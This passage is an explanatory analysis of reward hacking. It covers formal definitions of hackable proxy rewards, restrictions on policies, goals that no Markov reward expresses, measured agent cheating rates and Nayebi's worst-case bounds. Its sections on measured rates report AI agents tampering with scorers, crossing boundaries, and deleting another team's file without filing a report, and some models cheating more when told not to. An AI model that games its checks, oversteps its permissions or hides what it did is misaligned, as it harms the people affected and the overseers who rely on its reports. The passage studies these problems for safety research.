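The task reward is hackable in both versions. In the first, switching from "always solve climate change" to "always wash" raises the task return from 0 to 1 and lowers the true return from 100 to 1. But if the robot begins by doing nothing, apart from a one-in-a-billion chance of solving climate change, learning to wash dishes raises its true return from 0.0000001 to 1. In the second version, maximising the task reward leads to the flood and a true return of −50. A designer should worry far more about the second version than the first, but Theorem 1 doesn't distinguish them.

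The argument also depends on the robot having enough options for the two rewards to rank them differently. If it can only wash the dishes or do nothing, the task reward and the true reward are equivalent in both versions, so a narrow reward can be safe for a robot with limited abilities.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer a broad reward to a narrow one. On a large policy set, a reward that captures human values almost perfectly is still hackable unless it is exactly equivalent to the true reward. If hackability is a reason to reject the dishwashing reward, it is also a reason to reject nearly every attempt to encode human values. A better reason to include more of what people value is that it may reduce the loss from hacking, but showing this requires a separate argument about the size of that loss.

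### Restricting the policies

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, designers who optimise a reward must prevent hacking by limiting the possible policies or controlling the optimisation. Some limit on the policies always works, because removing policies never creates a hacking pair and a set with only one policy has none. But it is difficult to choose a limit that keeps the good policies.

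In the three-action example with the proxy (0, 1, 1), forbidding either b or c removes every hacking pair. The best remaining policy has a true return of 3 if b is forbidden, but only 1 if c is forbidden. The proxy gives b and c the same reward, so it can't be used to decide which one to forbid.

Some restrictions don't require this knowledge, such as allowing only policies with nearly optimal proxy return or little randomness, but they still allow hacking pairs. Restricting training to a finite set of policies guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, and the designer's proxy may still be hackable. If the finite set is a fine grid, an unhackable proxy has to be almost exact, as calculated in an earlier section.

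Another option is to forbid particular kinds of behaviour directly. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to plain reward optimisation, along with imitation learning and quantilizers, which choose at random among the top-scoring fraction of a reference policy's actions. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only replace the problem of specifying the right reward with the problem of specifying the right constraints. This seems right in general, but some constraints are much easier to write than a full reward. For example, a designer can ban an agent from touching the test files of a software task without having to define good software.

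Limiting a policy's distance from a reference policy usually leaves hacking pairs in the set, but it can bound how much true return falls during training. For a designer with an acceptable reference policy, such a bound is probably more useful than eliminating every hacking pair.

### Whether the definition is too strict

Laidlaw and colleagues call the 2022 requirement "clearly too restrictive" because an unhackable proxy would have to be a rescaled version of the true reward. This is roughly true for large policy sets, setting aside shaping and trivial rewards, but not for finite ones. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same kind of definition and acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety.

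Nearly every proxy fails the test, so the test rarely helps a designer choose between two proxies. The correlation and the angle are more useful for that.

A strict definition can be defended on the grounds that it covers behaviour no one has seen yet. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With better optimisation, it learned to cartwheel, which exceeded earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator. Someone who trusted a proxy after watching the earlier, weaker policies would have had no evidence about the new one. A guarantee that makes no assumption about the optimiser would have covered the new policy as well as the earlier ones.

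The theorem shows that a non-trivial proxy on a large policy set is guaranteed to be unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward. Any claim that a less accurate proxy is safe must therefore rely on something else, such as a smaller policy set, a particular optimiser or a tolerance for small losses. The definition is useful for finding the hidden assumption in such a claim, though it is a poor way to choose between proxies.

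### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

So far, we have assumed that the true goal is a Markov reward, one that ignores what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that this assumption can fail, because such rewards cannot produce every ordering of policies or trajectories. For any deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal, so the limitation concerns how a reward ranks the other policies.

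The two-state environment from the section on deterministic policies gives a simple case. Each action moves the agent to the state with the same number. Suppose a person wants the agent to take the same action in both states and doesn't care which action it is. The policies "to 0" and "to 1" are then equally good, and "stay" and "switch" are equally bad. Under every Markov reward, the returns satisfy

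J(to 0) + J(to 1) = 1.5 J(stay) + 0.5 J(switch).

If each good policy had a return at least as high as each bad one, the left side would be at least as large as the right, with equality only if all four returns were the same. Every non-trivial reward therefore gives some bad policy a higher return than some good one. The corrected Theorem 2 guarantees a non-trivial unhackable proxy on these four policies when the true goal is a Markov reward, but no such proxy exists for this goal.

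Adding memory to the state helps only partly. Suppose the reward is 1 for changing state on the first move and then staying put. The policies "to 0" and "to 1" each have a return of 1/2, because they change state from only one of the two starting states, while "stay" and "switch" have a return of 0. This reward ranks the four policies correctly. But if the agent can also see whether it has already moved, it can earn 1 every time by leaving its starting state and then staying put. That policy takes different first actions in the two states, which the person wanted to avoid.

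Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose actions a, b and c are worth exactly 0, 1 and 3, but the person judges a policy by its average outcome minus the variance. "Always b" scores 1. An even mixture of a and c has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores −0.75. Switching from "always b" to the mixture raises the expected reward but lowers the person's score, even though the reward for each individual outcome is correct.

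Some goals of this kind make hacking impossible instead. Suppose a person wants the proxy return to reach 0.95 and is indifferent to any improvement beyond that. Raising the proxy return then never makes the person worse off, on any policy set. The proxy and the goal are still not equivalent, because the person is indifferent between some policies that the proxy ranks differently. Theorem 1 rules out such a pair on the set of all stationary policies when both are Markov rewards.

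The gradient argument from the section on stochastic policies extends to any smooth goal, though this extension is an inference, not a published theorem. If the gradients of the goal and the proxy return are linearly independent or point in opposite directions at some fully random policy, there is a hacking pair near that policy. So a non-trivial proxy is unhackable on the fully random policies only if the goal is a non-decreasing function of the proxy return. A "good enough" goal can meet this condition by staying constant over some ranges of proxy return. Goals that involve variance, as in the example above, generally can't meet it with any Markov reward.

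### Measured rates of hacking

Pan and colleagues ran an early systematic experiment in 2022. Skalse and colleagues report that it used hand-built proxy rewards in several environments, and that optimising them led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The other four settings are not counterexamples to Theorem 1, because a hacking pair can exist even if training doesn't reach it. They also don't show that those proxies were harmless. In some of the experiments, the proxy and true returns rose together before the true return suddenly collapsed, so more optimisation might have led to hacking in more settings.

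These settings are also an unreliable guide to how common hacking is. Laidlaw and colleagues took their traffic, pandemic and glucose environments from Pan and colleagues, who had studied them as examples of reward hacking. Researchers can use such cases to test a remedy, but not to estimate how often hacking occurs.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which 20 finished models cheat on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

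According to Faisal, cheating in this test includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

These rates neither confirm nor refute an existence theorem, because each rate describes one policy and the theorem is about a whole set of policies. A model that never cheats may belong to a set that contains many hacking policies, and a model can cheat in every run even if the policy set contains no hacking pair. Suppose action b in the three-action example is a wrong answer that passes the tests. The proxy (0, 1, 1) is unhackable on the set of three deterministic policies, yet "always b" maximises the proxy and cheats every time.

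A hacking pair is defined by comparing the expected returns of two policies under two specified rewards. The cheating rate only counts the runs in which a model cheats, without specifying a second policy or a numerical true return. It also measures behaviour that the model learned in earlier training, from rewards that the test doesn't include.

The rates do support the distinction between whether a hack exists and how often models use it. All the models had the same kinds of opportunities to hack, yet the highest rate was almost 80 times the lowest. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) separates the two explicitly. It plants detectable hacks in terminal and coding tasks, so that a way to hack is known to exist, and measures how often each model uses it. This also avoids relying on human inspectors or AI judges, which Efroni considers potentially unreliable. But automatic detection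 may miss hacks that the designers didn't plan.

A rate also depends on the conditions of the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. Cheating fell from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models, however, cheated more when told not to. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Part of this gap may arise because the first figure is a share of successful attempts and the second is a share of all logs.

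### What "globally inevitable" means

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states that "reward hacking is globally inevitable". This claim comes from a different model than Theorem 1, one that concerns the resources needed to reach agreement, so it is not a stronger version of the theorem.

In that model, N agents, including humans, work on M tasks. Each task has D possible states and an objective that assigns every state a number between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely. They exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. A state can be an entire prompt or a record of an agent's actions, so D can be enormous.

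Two lower bounds support the claim about reward hacking. Proposition 3 covers agents with unlimited computing power who first establish shared initial beliefs by a particular method, using messages that each shift the evidence by a limited factor. In the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits,

where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. The cost therefore grows in proportion to the number of states.

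Proposition 5 covers agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' beliefs differ by ν and the protocol needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples. In the extreme version, ν is about e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so with 20 states 1/ν is about 485 million.

Nayebi infers that, with a finite number of samples, people will fail to check some rare, high-loss states. "Globally" refers to coverage of the whole state space. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the parts of the space that matter most for safety, which would make little sense if hacking were inevitable everywhere.

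Neither proposition involves a policy, a proxy return or a training process. Both are worst-case results, so they show that some combinations of beliefs and objectives lead to losses this large, but not that typical ones do. The extreme case is also less alarming than it looks, because the objective lies between 0 and 1, and a state with probability e⁻²⁰ can therefore change an average by at most e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. An error about such a state matters only if something makes the state common.

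In the previous section's example, a learned reward was too high for an action that made up 0.1% of its training data, and the optimal policy under that reward took the action every time. Nayebi's bounds give a reason to expect similar errors in large tasks, where checking every state is impractical. If such an error changes how the proxy ranks policies, and the other assumptions of Theorem 1 hold, a hacking pair exists. Whether training reaches it depends on the starting policy, the optimiser and how long training continues.
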